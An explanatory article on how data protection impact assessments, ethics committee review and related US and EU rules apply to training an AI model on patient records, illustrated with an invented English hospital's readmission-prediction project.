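# Data protection impact assessments and ethics review for AI trained on patient data

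## What a data protection impact assessment and an ethics review each examine

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written analysis of how a planned use of personal data could affect the people the data describe. The organisation planning the use writes it before starting. In an ethics review, an independent committee decides whether research involving people, or information about them, may go ahead. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a hospital, university or company that trains a machine-learning model on patient records often has to complete both.

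A DPIA and an ethics review both cover privacy, so they are easy to confuse. The most important difference is that an organisation carries out its own DPIA, whereas people with no stake in the project carry out an ethics review. Rules set out what the organisation must consider in a DPIA and when it must consult a regulator. Ethics reviewers are independent, but they rely heavily on what the project team tells them.

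### An invented hospital project

In this invented example, a hospital in England holds ten years of dated records on 400,000 patients, covering admissions, discharges, diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. It wants to train a model that predicts, on the day a patient goes home, whether that patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. A partner company wants a copy of the trained model to build into software for other hospitals. Sharing the model raises a privacy question even though the company does not want the records themselves, because of how training works.

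A model of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, which start at arbitrary values. During training, the computer runs a patient's history through the formula to get a probability of readmission, compares it with what happened to that patient, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In symbols, a parameter θ becomes θ − ηg, where g is the rate at which the error grows as θ grows and η is a small step size. The computer repeats this for all 400,000 patients, usually several times, so the final parameters depend on individual records. A pattern common to thousands of patients, such as frequent readmission among people with heart failure, repeatedly shifts the parameters the same way, and no single patient contributes much to it. But if a patient has a unique combination of diagnoses and no general pattern predicts the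 outcome, the model can reduce its error only by fitting that one record. It then retains details specific to that record, which is called memorisation, and someone with a copy of the model may be able to detect this. A few simpler methods, such as nearest-neighbour prediction, store training records in the model itself.

### The data and the people who answer for them

Most of the vocabulary comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU. Personal data are any information about a living person whom someone can identify, directly or indirectly, by means they are reasonably likely to use. Data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, from which nobody can identify a person by such means.

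Pseudonymised data fall between named and anonymous records. The hospital replaces each name and NHS number with a code but keeps each patient's events linked. These are still personal data when the hospital holds them. The readmission project can hardly avoid using them, because a model cannot learn which patients return unless their first and second admissions are linked.

"De-identified" is a looser term, which causes confusion. In a single sentence, NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance for health and care organisations, describes the clinical data in the national COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database as de-identified before upload and the data users can see as pseudonymised. Other writers use "de-identified" for data they believe to be anonymous. Removing names is often not enough to make data anonymous. NHS England gives the example of a local area, a rare disease and a very young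 age, which together may identify one child, particularly if the child has been in the news.

EU institutions are still arguing over the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi objected in *Omnibus Table GDPR* (2026) that the change would tie the test to what a particular controller can do and would weaken protection against identification by inference or by linking datasets. Member states also opposed the change, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and the position they announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) keeps the existing definition. They would, however, allow some use of sensitive data in developing AI systems, with added safeguards, and would exempt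 scientific research from certain obligations, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported the next day. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position by then, and the present GDPR applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

The GDPR gives health data extra protection as a "special category", alongside genetic data and information on matters such as religion or sexual orientation. Processing means almost anything an organisation can do with data, including storing it, and the GDPR forbids it for special-category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Providing care is one exception and scientific research with legal safeguards is another, so the hospital cannot assume that its reason for holding the records also covers training a model on them.

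The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is responsible for the DPIA. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. NHS England advises health organisations to make sure they are the controller, or a joint controller, when they sign agreements with technology suppliers. In the invented project, the hospital is clearly a controller. If the partner company only ran the training on the hospital's instructions, it would be a processor. But the company wants a copy of the model for its own products, and if that copy contains personal data, the company becomes a controller too.

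Doctors and hospitals also owe patients a duty of confidentiality, which is separate from data protection law and older than it. When a clinician reads a record to treat a patient, the law treats the patient's consent as implied. Training a model for the benefit of future patients is a secondary use, which NHS England treats as a purpose beyond the individual's own care. Explicit consent would satisfy the duty, but collecting it from 400,000 people is impractical. The usual route in England is to apply to the Confidentiality Advisory Group, a body within the Health Research Authority (HRA), for section 251 support, which permits the use of confidential patient information without consent. The duty also continues after death, as NHS England points out, whereas the UK GDPR covers only living people. Ten years of hospital records will include many people who have since died, so a project team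 that considered only data protection law would overlook those patients.

### The impact assessment

Where processing is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must carry out a DPIA before the processing starts. Article 35(7) sets out four things that it must contain:

1. *A systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes.* The hospital would trace the records from its own systems to the finished model, and then trace the model to the company.
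2. *An assessment of necessity and proportionality in relation to those purposes.* Does a readmission model need all ten years, or would five do? Does it need exact dates?
3. *An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms.* These are risks to patients. The hospital may also worry about fines or bad publicity, but those are a separate matter.
4. *The measures planned to address the risks*, including security and the means of showing that the controller complies with the law.

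The third item covers more than leaks. *How do we do a DPIA?*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, lists harms including discrimination, loss of access to services, and re-identification of pseudonymised data. The ICO tells controllers to weigh both likelihood and severity, so a small but real chance of very serious harm can count as high risk, and so can a high chance of widespread minor harm. For a readmission model, this means considering whether it works worse for some groups of patients than for others, which encryption would not fix.

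The law does not name an official to sign the DPIA, and the ICO leaves each organisation to decide who carries it out and who approves it. An organisation may hire an outside firm to write the DPIA but remains responsible for the result. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has drafted an optional standard form. Its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) has a field for the date on which "a responsible official" approved the document, and it ends with a choice between rejecting it, approving it, approving it on conditions, or sending it to the regulator. A DPIA can therefore stop a project, but the decision to stop is usually the controller's own. The EDPB opened the form to comment until 9 June 2026, after which national regulators were to adopt it or align their own forms with it (*Enhancing compliance and consistency*,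 2026).

The data protection officer (DPO) is the organisation's in-house adviser on data protection law, and must be able to act independently. A controller that has a DPO must ask for the DPO's advice on the DPIA. It need not follow that advice, but the ICO expects it to record its reasons in writing if it does not. The DPO then monitors whether the organisation puts the promised safeguards in place. Having the DPO write the whole assessment would be a poor arrangement, because they would then be advising on their own work.

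Patients have a weaker position than the DPO. Article 35 requires the controller to seek the views of the people concerned only "where appropriate". The ICO reads this fairly strictly and says controllers should consult people or their representatives unless there is a good reason not to, and record the reason if they don't. Writing to all 400,000 patients would take the hospital a great deal of effort, but it could put the plan to a patient panel.

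If the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the planned safeguards, is still high, the controller must consult the regulator and wait for its response. The ICO says within 10 days whether it accepts the case, and gives written advice within eight weeks of receiving the DPIA, or 14 weeks in complex cases. It may be content for the project to proceed, advise further safeguards, issue a formal warning, or limit or ban the processing. If the controller judges the residual risk acceptable, it need not show the DPIA to any regulator. This gives a hospital an incentive to score its residual risk as "medium" and avoid a wait of two months or more. EU countries can close part of this gap, since the GDPR lets them pass laws requiring consultation or prior authorisation for processing in the public interest, including public health.

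A company or university outside the hospital can still see the impact assessment as an external approval. Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research*, reported on a workshop about AI projects in UK healthcare, which need approval from the healthcare provider's information governance team. People who develop and adopt AI often said that projects get stuck at the impact assessment, and the workshop called for more standard processes across NHS trusts. However, the information governance team is part of the hospital, which is the data controller. Its job is to protect the hospital's compliance as well as the patients, and another hospital's team may reach a different decision about the same model.

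Clarke (2009) traces the privacy impact assessment, the DPIA's predecessor, to the technology assessments that a US congressional office produced from 1972 and the environmental impact statements that the US began to require for major projects in 1970. Privacy commissioners in Canada and New Zealand developed the method during the 1990s. Health care was an early user, and a 1999 law in Alberta required public health agencies to carry out such assessments. The UK regulator published a handbook in 2007. The EU's 1995 data protection directive instead required countries to identify risky processing and have it examined before it began, which was called "prior checking". About 17 countries put this into law, but unevenly. The GDPR moved most of the work to the controller and kept the regulator for cases where high risk remains.

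Clarke also records that where the law required only that an environmental statement exist, a developer could gloss over the damage and still win approval. Partly for this reason, advocates of privacy assessment preferred the word "assessment" to "statement", to emphasize consultation and changes to the design. Clarke thought that US federal agencies had missed this point and turned the exercise into a legal checklist. A controller can do the same with Article 35 by filling in all four parts without changing its project.

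### The ethics review

Ethics committees were created to oversee medical experiments on people. In 1964 the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, a set of principles for doctors doing research on people, and in 1975 it added that an independent committee should consider each experimental protocol. In the United States, the public learned in 1972 that government doctors in the Tuskegee study had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which made review boards a condition of federal funding for research on people and set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report of 1979. The report rests on three principles: respect for persons, from which informed consent follows; beneficence, the weighing of harms and benefits; and justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from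 it.

A study of old records does not fit this tradition well. The researchers will not meet the 400,000 patients or give them a drug. The risk to patients comes from what others could learn about them, and the hospital cannot practically obtain their consent, which is the usual protection.

The HRA and the devolved governments brought in the current UK rules, the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), on 28 April 2026. There are more than 80 NHS committees, which the HRA says handle around 6,000 applications. Their members are unpaid volunteers. The HRA's *People like you review health and social care research studies* reports over 900 members, more than 280 of them lay. A meeting needs at least five members, including the chair and one lay member. Under the HRA's definition, a lawyer, an academic ethicist or a vet can qualify as lay, while healthcare and social care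 professionals have their own designations. No seat is reserved for someone who knows machine learning. A committee may ask a specialist referee about a topic such as memorisation, but the referee takes no part in the decision.

The committee mainly considers whether the expected benefits, to participants or other people, outweigh the risks and inconveniences to participants. Its opinion can be favourable, favourable with conditions, or unfavourable. A project that needs this review cannot start without a favourable opinion, and the committee can reconsider that opinion if new information emerges. This is a firmer check than the DPIA because the hospital cannot overrule the committee by writing down its reasons.

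Ethics review is also a narrower check than many people assume. Committees do not investigate whether the information in an application is true. They must not approve research that they believe would break the law, but they do not give opinions on legal questions, and they expect to rely on other bodies for matters within those bodies' remit. Suppose the hospital describes the trained model as anonymous in its application. The committee has no duty to test that claim. If the DPIA repeats the claim and rates the residual risk as low, the ICO will not see the DPIA, and the company may receive its copy of the model without anyone outside the project having checked that the model is anonymous.

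The American counterpart of the ethics committee is the institutional review board (IRB). Federal rules require it too to have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. A university or hospital may run its own IRB, whereas UK committees are independent of the organisations whose research they review.

| | DPIA | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|
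| Question | Is this use of personal data necessary and proportionate, and how could it harm the people in the data? | Do the expected benefits outweigh the risks and burdens to participants? |
| Decision-maker | The controller, after advice from its DPO; the regulator has a say if high risk remains | An independent committee; in the US, an IRB |
| Legal force | A legal duty in the EU and UK where high risk is likely; the regulator can limit or ban the processing | Where a project needs review, it cannot start without a favourable opinion |
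| Timing | Before processing starts, and again when the risk changes; 8 to 14 weeks more if the ICO must advise | Before research starts; in the UK, a first outcome within 30 days of a valid application and a final one within 10 days of any further information |
| Publicity | Publication is good practice in the UK, not a general duty | UK committees publish a summary and the outcome of all research they review |

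## Deciding which reviews a training project needs

The hospital in the invented example has to work out which reviews apply before anyone extracts a record. Extraction already counts as processing, so a team that pulls the data first to see whether the idea works has missed the deadline for a DPIA. The screening goes in this order:

1. Establish whether the records are personal data for anyone involved. If they are, data protection law applies.
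2. Compare the project with the three cases in Article 35(3) of the GDPR, and then with the national regulator's list.
3. If the answer is still unclear, count how many of the European regulators' nine risk criteria the project meets.
4. Decide whether the project is research.
5. If it is research, find out whether the people training the model can identify patients. If they can't, the project may not need an ethics committee.
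6. Record the answers and the reasons for them.

### When the law requires a DPIA

Article 35(3) lists three kinds of processing that always need a DPIA: systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them, large-scale use of special-category data or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of a public place. The readmission project needs a DPIA because it uses the health records of 400,000 people, which is a large-scale use of special-category data.

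The GDPR sets no numerical threshold for "large scale". The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (WP248, 2017) suggest considering the number of people, the volume and range of data, the duration of the processing and the area it covers. The Working Party was the group of EU regulators that preceded the EDPB. A ten-year extract from a whole hospital is clearly large scale. A study of 300 patients from one clinic is harder to classify, so the national lists and the nine criteria matter more there.

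Each national regulator must publish a list of processing that needs a DPIA. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EDPB issued 22 opinions on draft lists in September 2018, asking some regulators to add entries and others to remove them. The lists still differ from country to country. The ICO's list requires a DPIA for innovative technology, including AI, when the project also meets any one of the nine criteria. It has a similar entry for "invisible processing", where an organisation gets data from someone else and cannot practically inform the people concerned. That entry could apply to a university or company that receives records from a hospital. NHS England's guidance requires health organisations in England to complete a DPIA before implementing any AI-based technology.

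The nine criteria come from WP248. A project that meets two of them needs a DPIA in most cases, and sometimes meeting one is enough. The table shows the readmission project's scores at the training stage.

| Criterion | The readmission project | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring, including prediction | The model predicts a health outcome for each patient | Yes |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Training decides nothing about anyone, though later use might | Not yet |
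| Systematic monitoring | The hospital collected the records to treat people, not to observe them | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Diagnoses, test results, prescriptions | Yes |
| Large scale | 400,000 patients over ten years | Yes |
| Matching or combining datasets | All the records come from one hospital; adding GP records could change the answer | No |
| Vulnerable people | WP248 names patients as an example | Yes |
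| Innovative technology | Likely for a neural network, doubtful for a simple statistical formula | Probably |
| Preventing people from exercising a right or using a service | Coding the records may make it harder to act on a patient's request | Arguable |

Four clear matches is twice the usual threshold. The "arguable" entry in the last row follows an example in WP248, an archive of pseudonymised sensitive data from research projects or clinical trials. The regulators judged that such an archive would probably need a DPIA, partly because it prevents people from exercising a right. They did not explain how, but a likely reason is that researchers who see only codes cannot find a particular patient's record to correct or delete it. The example also means that a hospital cannot avoid a DPIA just by replacing names with codes.

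Under WP248, the more criteria a project meets, the more likely it is to need a DPIA, regardless of the safeguards the controller plans. The assessment should cover whether those safeguards work.

Some processing meets two criteria but still may not need a DPIA. A single doctor's patient files involve sensitive data and vulnerable people, yet the Working Party put them among the cases that probably do not need one. Under a GDPR recital, a single doctor's processing should not count as large-scale. But that example concerns ordinary practice. If the same doctor trained a predictive model on the files, the project would also involve scoring, and probably new technology. Almost any model that makes predictions about patients will meet at least three criteria, so it is rarely worth arguing at length about whether to do a DPIA.

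A few exceptions can save work. Several hospitals training the same kind of model on the same kind of records may share one DPIA, provided they justify sharing it and each carries out its measures. A regulator may publish a list of processing that needs no DPIA. A DPIA that lawmakers carried out when they authorised a specific use of data can also be enough. A hospital that later buys the model may draw on the supplier's DPIA but must do its own, because its patients, staff and systems are different.

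If a project appears to meet the criteria but the controller decides that high risk is unlikely, the controller should document its reasons and include the DPO's views. Failing to carry out a required DPIA can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the UK, the fixed sum is £8.7 million.

### Research, service evaluation or product development

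The need for a DPIA does not depend on what the hospital calls the project. For ethics review, the label matters a great deal.

The UK's policy framework for health and social care research defines research as an attempt to gain generalisable or transferable new knowledge using sound methods. Under the Health Research Authority's online tool, a project is research if it randomises people to different groups, requires care that departs from accepted standards, or aims for findings that apply elsewhere. A service evaluation judges how well an existing service works, a clinical audit compares a service with a set standard, and quality improvement changes a local process and measures the result. These three activities do not normally go to an ethics committee.

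Training the readmission model involves no randomisation and changes nobody's care, so whether it counts as research depends on where the findings will apply. If the hospital wanted the model only for its own wards, it could reasonably call the work quality improvement. But the partner company wants software that works in other hospitals, so it needs evidence that the model works on patients and hospitals outside the training data. That evidence would be a transferable finding, which makes the work research even if the company calls it "product development" and has no interest in producing knowledge.

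The training calculations and the risk that the model memorises a patient's record are the same whether the hospital files the project as research or as quality improvement. Yet only projects filed as research go to an independent committee, and the team normally chooses how to file. It can ask the HRA for advice, but a team in a hurry has an incentive not to ask, because the advice could lead to a review that delays the project.

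In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google's DeepMind identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. The trust treated this as direct care and relied on patients' implied consent. The National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, disagreed because the purpose was to test the app. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office found that the trust had not complied with data protection law. The trust did a privacy impact assessment only after DeepMind had the records.

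Data protection law also uses the word "research", but more broadly. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 includes commercial research in its definition, as long as the work can reasonably be described as scientific. A hospital may want to rely on the research exception for health data in its DPIA while telling its research office that the project is only a service evaluation. The two descriptions are hard to defend together, so someone should compare the documents before either is final.

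A project's classification can also change after training. If an organisation has used data for research and later wants to use them to deliver care, NHS England expects it to tell people before the new use begins, establish a new legal basis, update the DPIA and get ethical approval where appropriate. If the hospital plans from the start to run the model on its wards, it may as well include that use in the first round of paperwork.

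### When the researchers cannot identify the patients

Even a research project may not need ethics committee review. From 2011 until April 2026, the governance arrangements for UK ethics committees exempted research that used only information the health service had already collected during normal care, provided the research team could not identify the patients. The new policy document replaced those arrangements, so a team claiming the exemption should check and cite the current wording.

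The exemption depends on whether the research team can identify the patients. Suppose hospital staff outside the project pseudonymise the records and keep the key, and a university team then trains the model on the coded records inside a secure data environment. The project can qualify if the university team cannot work out who the patients are. A project in which the hospital's own analysts train the model and can look up any patient does not qualify. A team that has to apply for approval to use confidential information without consent also needs an ethics committee's opinion, because the English regulations require both for medical research.

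The university's coded records are still personal data for the hospital, which has the key. The hospital must therefore do a DPIA, even though the project does not need ethics review. Under the ethics exemption, it is enough that the researchers cannot identify patients. A DPIA must also consider what could happen to patients at every later stage, including risks that remain when the researchers never see a name, such as the model memorising patient records or making worse predictions for some groups.

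A project that qualifies for the exemption may have a DPIA but no ethics review, and the hospital approves the DPIA itself. Hospitals often add their own checks, such as a data access committee, but the exemption does not require them.

EU countries set their own rules on ethics review of research using existing records, since the GDPR does not require it. A researcher's duties under data protection law can also differ from the hospital's. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. They remain personal data for the organisation that can reverse the coding. A university might therefore not need a DPIA for coded data even when the hospital that supplied them does.

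### The United States

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on ethics review, applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, and to other research if an institution chooses to apply it. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. It may not apply at all to a private company training a model with its own money.

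A project under the Common Rule can avoid committee review if it does not involve "human subjects". Under 45 CFR 46.102, a study of existing records involves human subjects only if it uses identifiable private information about living people, meaning information from which the investigator can readily ascertain who they are. According to federal guidance, research on coded data does not involve human subjects if nobody collected the data specifically for the project and the holder of the key has agreed never to release the key to the investigators.

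Second, the project may be exempt under 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4), which covers secondary research on identifiable information. One part of this exemption applies where the investigator records the information in a form that no longer readily identifies patients, and does not contact them or try to re-identify them. Another applies where federal health privacy law already regulates the investigator's use of the information for research, health care operations or public health. Under this part, a hospital's researchers could even train on fully named records and still be exempt. An institution usually has someone confirm the exemption, but the full IRB does not have to meet.

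The US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers most healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. For research on identifiable records, it generally requires each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an IRB or a privacy board. A hospital's project can therefore be exempt from review under the Common Rule and still need a waiver from the hospital's IRB. It needs no waiver if it counts as health care operations, which include quality improvement whose primary purpose is not to produce generalizable knowledge.

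HIPAA no longer applies once a hospital has de-identified its records by one of two routes:

- *Safe Harbor.* The hospital removes 18 types of identifier and must not actually know that what remains could identify someone. The 18 include names, most geographic detail below the level of a state, ages over 89, and every date linked to the patient except the year.
- *Expert Determination.* Someone with suitable statistical knowledge determines that there is a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results.

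Safe Harbor is a poor fit for the readmission project because it removes admission and discharge dates. The hospital could record whether each patient was readmitted within 30 days before deleting the dates, but the model would lose much of the timing in each patient's history. An expert might accept a method such as shifting all of one patient's dates by the same random number of days, which keeps the intervals. HIPAA also allows the hospital to share a "limited data set" for research under a data use agreement. This data set can include full dates and doesn't require patient authorisation or a waiver, but HIPAA still protects it.

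Either American route to de-identification allows the hospital to attach a code so that it can re-identify patients later, provided it does not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how to reverse it. Records that count as "de-identified" in the United States may therefore be pseudonymised data under European law, and still personal data for the hospital. An American partner's assurance that coded data are "de-identified" does not establish that a European hospital can skip a DPIA.

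The table compares the three sets of rules for a large project that everyone agrees is research.

| What the training team receives | DPIA in the UK or EU | UK ethics committee | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named records | Yes | Yes | Often exempt from review if HIPAA applies, but the hospital needs authorisation or a waiver |
| Coded records, with the key kept by the hospital | Yes, for the hospital | Exempt if the team cannot identify patients | Not human subjects research if the team cannot get the key |
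| Anonymous data | Not for training, but possibly for the work of making the data anonymous | Exempt | No committee review |

No federal law requires an American hospital to write a DPIA. The nearest equivalent is the risk analysis under HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information but does not require the hospital to consider whether its model discriminates.

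Some states require more, though often not of hospitals. Virginia has required data protection assessments for profiling and targeted advertising since January 2023, as Rijo notes, and California's rules on risk assessments took effect in January 2026. But Virginia exempts organisations that HIPAA covers, as well as non-profits and universities, and California exempts patient information that falls under HIPAA or the state's own medical privacy law. As a result, a wellness-app company training a model on what its users type in may have to do an assessment when a hospital training on full medical records does not. California does require that contracts to sell or license de-identified patient information forbid re-identification.

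Maryland requires all research on human subjects in the state to follow the federal ethics rules, including privately funded research that those rules would not otherwise cover. A study of old records may still not need review by an ethics committee, because the federal definitions and exemptions also apply.

### Permits under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, will soon give developers in the EU another way to obtain patient data, through a common system for reusing health data across member states. *Data protection and AI in healthcare*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, distinguishes this kind of external access from a hospital's use of its own records, which German law already covers in separate research provisions. A German hospital that trains AI on its own patients' data can use those provisions without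 waiting for the new system.

Under the Regulation, applicants request a data permit from a national health data access body. The permitted purposes include scientific research related to health or care, which can include training, testing and evaluating algorithms. Both companies and universities may apply. The Regulation forbids some uses, including advertising and decisions that would harm a person or group, such as refusing them insurance.

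The applicant must explain what data it needs and why. Anonymised data are the default, and an applicant that wants pseudonymised data, as a readmission project probably would, must justify the request. The access body normally has three months to decide after receiving a complete application, and may take three more. A permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once. The developer works in a secure processing environment and may download only non-personal data, so it can take a trained model out only if the model contains no personal data. Patients have a right to opt out.

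The permit does not replace the data protection impact assessment or the ethics review. An applicant for pseudonymised data must explain how it will comply with the GDPR and, where national law requires an ethical assessment, provide information on it. The same project might therefore need ethics committee review in one country but not in another. The permit holder is the controller for its work on pseudonymised data in the secure environment, and Article 35 applies to it as usual. Still, the access body provides an outside check on the purpose and the choice of data, which an exempt project may not get today.

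The Regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use, including those on electronic health records, apply from 26 March 2029. The rules for some other categories, including genetic data and clinical trial data, apply from 26 March 2031. The system does not cover the UK, so the invented English hospital could not use it to share its records.

### Pending changes to the EU's DPIA rules

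The proposed Digital Omnibus would replace the varying national lists. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB would have to develop EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA, as well as a template and a methodology. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, welcomed this part of the proposal in a joint opinion in February 2026.

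None of the proposed Digital Omnibus changes was law in early December 2026, and Parliament had not settled its position. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* (2026). Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business lobby that wants further simplification, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks have paused because its largest political group, the EPP, is split. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that national leaders had called for agreement on all pending Omnibus packages before the end of the year, which now looks unlikely.

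Until a new law passes, a project team should use its national regulator's list. EU-wide lists would matter most for small studies and for projects in several countries. For a project the size of the readmission model, Article 35(3) already determines whether an impact assessment is required.

The EDPB's draft template does not depend on the Omnibus. It has a field for the reasons for doing a DPIA, with references to Article 35(3) and WP248, so a team that has recorded its screening can copy the result there. The law firm Matheson notes in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* that the form may become mandatory.

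### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act adds a similarly named assessment, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which certain organisations must carry out before they first use certain high-risk AI systems. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") and mainly applies to public bodies and private providers of public services. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it will affect, how it could harm those people, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

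Training a model does not by itself trigger a FRIA. The AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. The legal scholar Douwe Korff considers these exemptions unjustified, according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026). The GDPR does not exempt research or pre-market testing from Article 35, so in a typical project the DPIA comes years before any FRIA and covers the training data as well as the finished system.

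Even a hospital that uses the finished model may not need a FRIA. Article 27 requires one for most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding who is eligible for essential public services and triaging emergency patients. It does not apply to software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. An EU hospital would probably not need a FRIA if its doctors only looked at the readmission score before discharging a patient, but a public hospital might need one if it used the score to decide who qualified for home nursing.

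Where both duties apply, the FRIA complements the DPIA, and the hospital does not have to repeat work it has already done. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, has one shared project description followed by separate risk assessments. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the FRIA's results whatever level of risk it finds, which is not the case for a DPIA. EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The postponement is in a separate AI part of the Omnibus, which the Council was due to approve on 29 June 2026.

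## Describing the data, the purpose and who is responsible

Article 35 puts the description of the processing first, and the rest of the DPIA depends on it. If the hospital forgets to list a copy of the data, nobody will assess the risks of that copy. The invented readmission project now includes a university team, added to show how responsibilities divide. The team trains the model inside the hospital's secure data environment, and the company still expects a copy of the finished model.

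### The data map

A data map lists every place that will hold the records or anything the team makes from them, and who can access each place. Standard forms help with some of this. Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, an NHS trust's form, offers ten bands for the number of people in the dataset. The top band starts at 100,001, so the readmission project would fall in the same band as a database of the whole country. The template from DPD en xarxa suits a training project better because it has fields for the source and retention period of each type of data, the stage the AI system has reached, and whether a less intrusive method, such as training on synthetic (artificial) records, could give the same results.

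The hospital's map might look like this, with invented figures throughout.

| Location | Contents | Kept for | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source systems (admissions, laboratory, pharmacy) | Named records of 400,000 patients | The usual period for care records | Clinical staff; two hospital data engineers |
| Extract and code key | Ten years of records, and the list matching codes to patients | Extract: 30 days. Key: until the study ends | The two data engineers |
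| Training set | Coded histories of 320,000 patients | One year after the study ends | Six university analysts; system administrators |
| Validation set | Coded histories of another 40,000 | One year after the study ends | The same people |
| Test set | Coded histories of the last 40,000 | One year after the study ends | Administrators; one analyst, for the final test only |
| Model file | Parameters, and possibly details of individual patients | Until the hospital retires the model; the contract sets the period for the company's copy | University analysts; after release, the company and perhaps its customers |
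| Logs and checkpoints | Error messages that may quote records; saved versions of the half-trained model | 90 days | University analysts; administrators; any software supplier that receives error reports |
| Outputs | Performance tables and charts; a risk score for each test patient | Tables and charts: permanently. Scores: as long as the test set | Tables and charts: output checkers, then the public. Scores: university analysts |

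The analysts use the validation set to compare versions of the model during development, and the test set to measure how well the chosen version performs on patients whose data were not used to choose it. They divide the data by patient rather than by admission. Otherwise, one person's first stay could be in the training set and their second in the test set, and the model would score well partly because it had already learned from that person's data.

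The last three rows are the easiest to forget. A checkpoint can memorise patient records just as the final model can, and a programmer who is debugging may print a real record into a log. Risk scores are also new health data, because each one is a prediction about a particular person. Backups need rows too if the hospital keeps them longer than the originals. Whoever fills in the last column should copy it from the system's permissions, since a project plan may be out of date.

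### Stating the purpose

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a controller must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. A hospital that collected its records to treat patients must therefore explain why it may also train a model on them.

The hospital could state its purpose as "To develop a model that estimates, on the day of discharge, the probability of an unplanned readmission within 30 days, and to test whether it works at other hospitals." A statement such as "To improve care using AI" would be too vague, because almost any data field and any model would fit it. The hospital should also state what the purpose excludes, such as predicting other outcomes or adapting the model for insurers. The company's plan to sell software is a separate purpose and needs its own entry.

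Under EU law, further use of data for scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose if the controller has suitable safeguards. Arga e Lima (2025) argues in *AI and healthcare* that a developer must still work through the compatibility factors in Article 6(4), especially the sensitivity of health data. The other factors include the link between the old and new purposes, the relationship between the patient and the controller, and the possible consequences for the patient.

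A general-purpose model is a harder case. Suppose the university wanted to train a model to predict the next event of any kind in a patient's record, and to adapt it later to tasks nobody has yet chosen. Arga e Lima offers some support for treating the training of such a model as a purpose in itself. He argues that training can be scientific research because it extracts general patterns from data and so adds to knowledge. He cites *Kneschke v. LAION*, in which a Hamburg court decided in 2024 that collecting training data counted as research, since research includes preparatory steps and need not succeed. But that was a copyright case, and the court was not deciding what a hospital may do with confidential records.

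An open-ended purpose defeats the other tests in the DPIA, because any field might help with some future task and the hospital could never call one unnecessary. A better approach is to treat the training as a bounded study with its own question, such as whether one general model predicts five named outcomes as well as five separate models do. Each later use would then need a new assessment. The data holder's terms for releasing the records also matter, and they often permit less than the law does. If a data sharing agreement covers only one disease, calling a project research does not widen it. This problem arose with Foresight, a model that researchers trained under a Covid-19 data agreement.

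### The legal basis and the two kinds of consent

The hospital must identify both a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, which applies to all personal data, and an exception under Article 9, which applies to health data.

For Article 6, an NHS hospital or a public university would normally rely on its public task, meaning work that the law gives it to do. A private company would more likely rely on legitimate interests, which requires it to weigh its interest against patients' interests and rights. For Article 9, all of them would most naturally rely on the scientific research exception. Arga e Lima sets out three conditions for it: the purpose must be scientific research, EU or national law must provide for it, and the controller must limit the processing to what is strictly necessary, with safeguards. He excludes later commercial exploitation of the model. The company could therefore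 take part in the study under the research exception, but could not rely on it to run a commercial service on patients' data. UK law adds that the research must be in the public interest.

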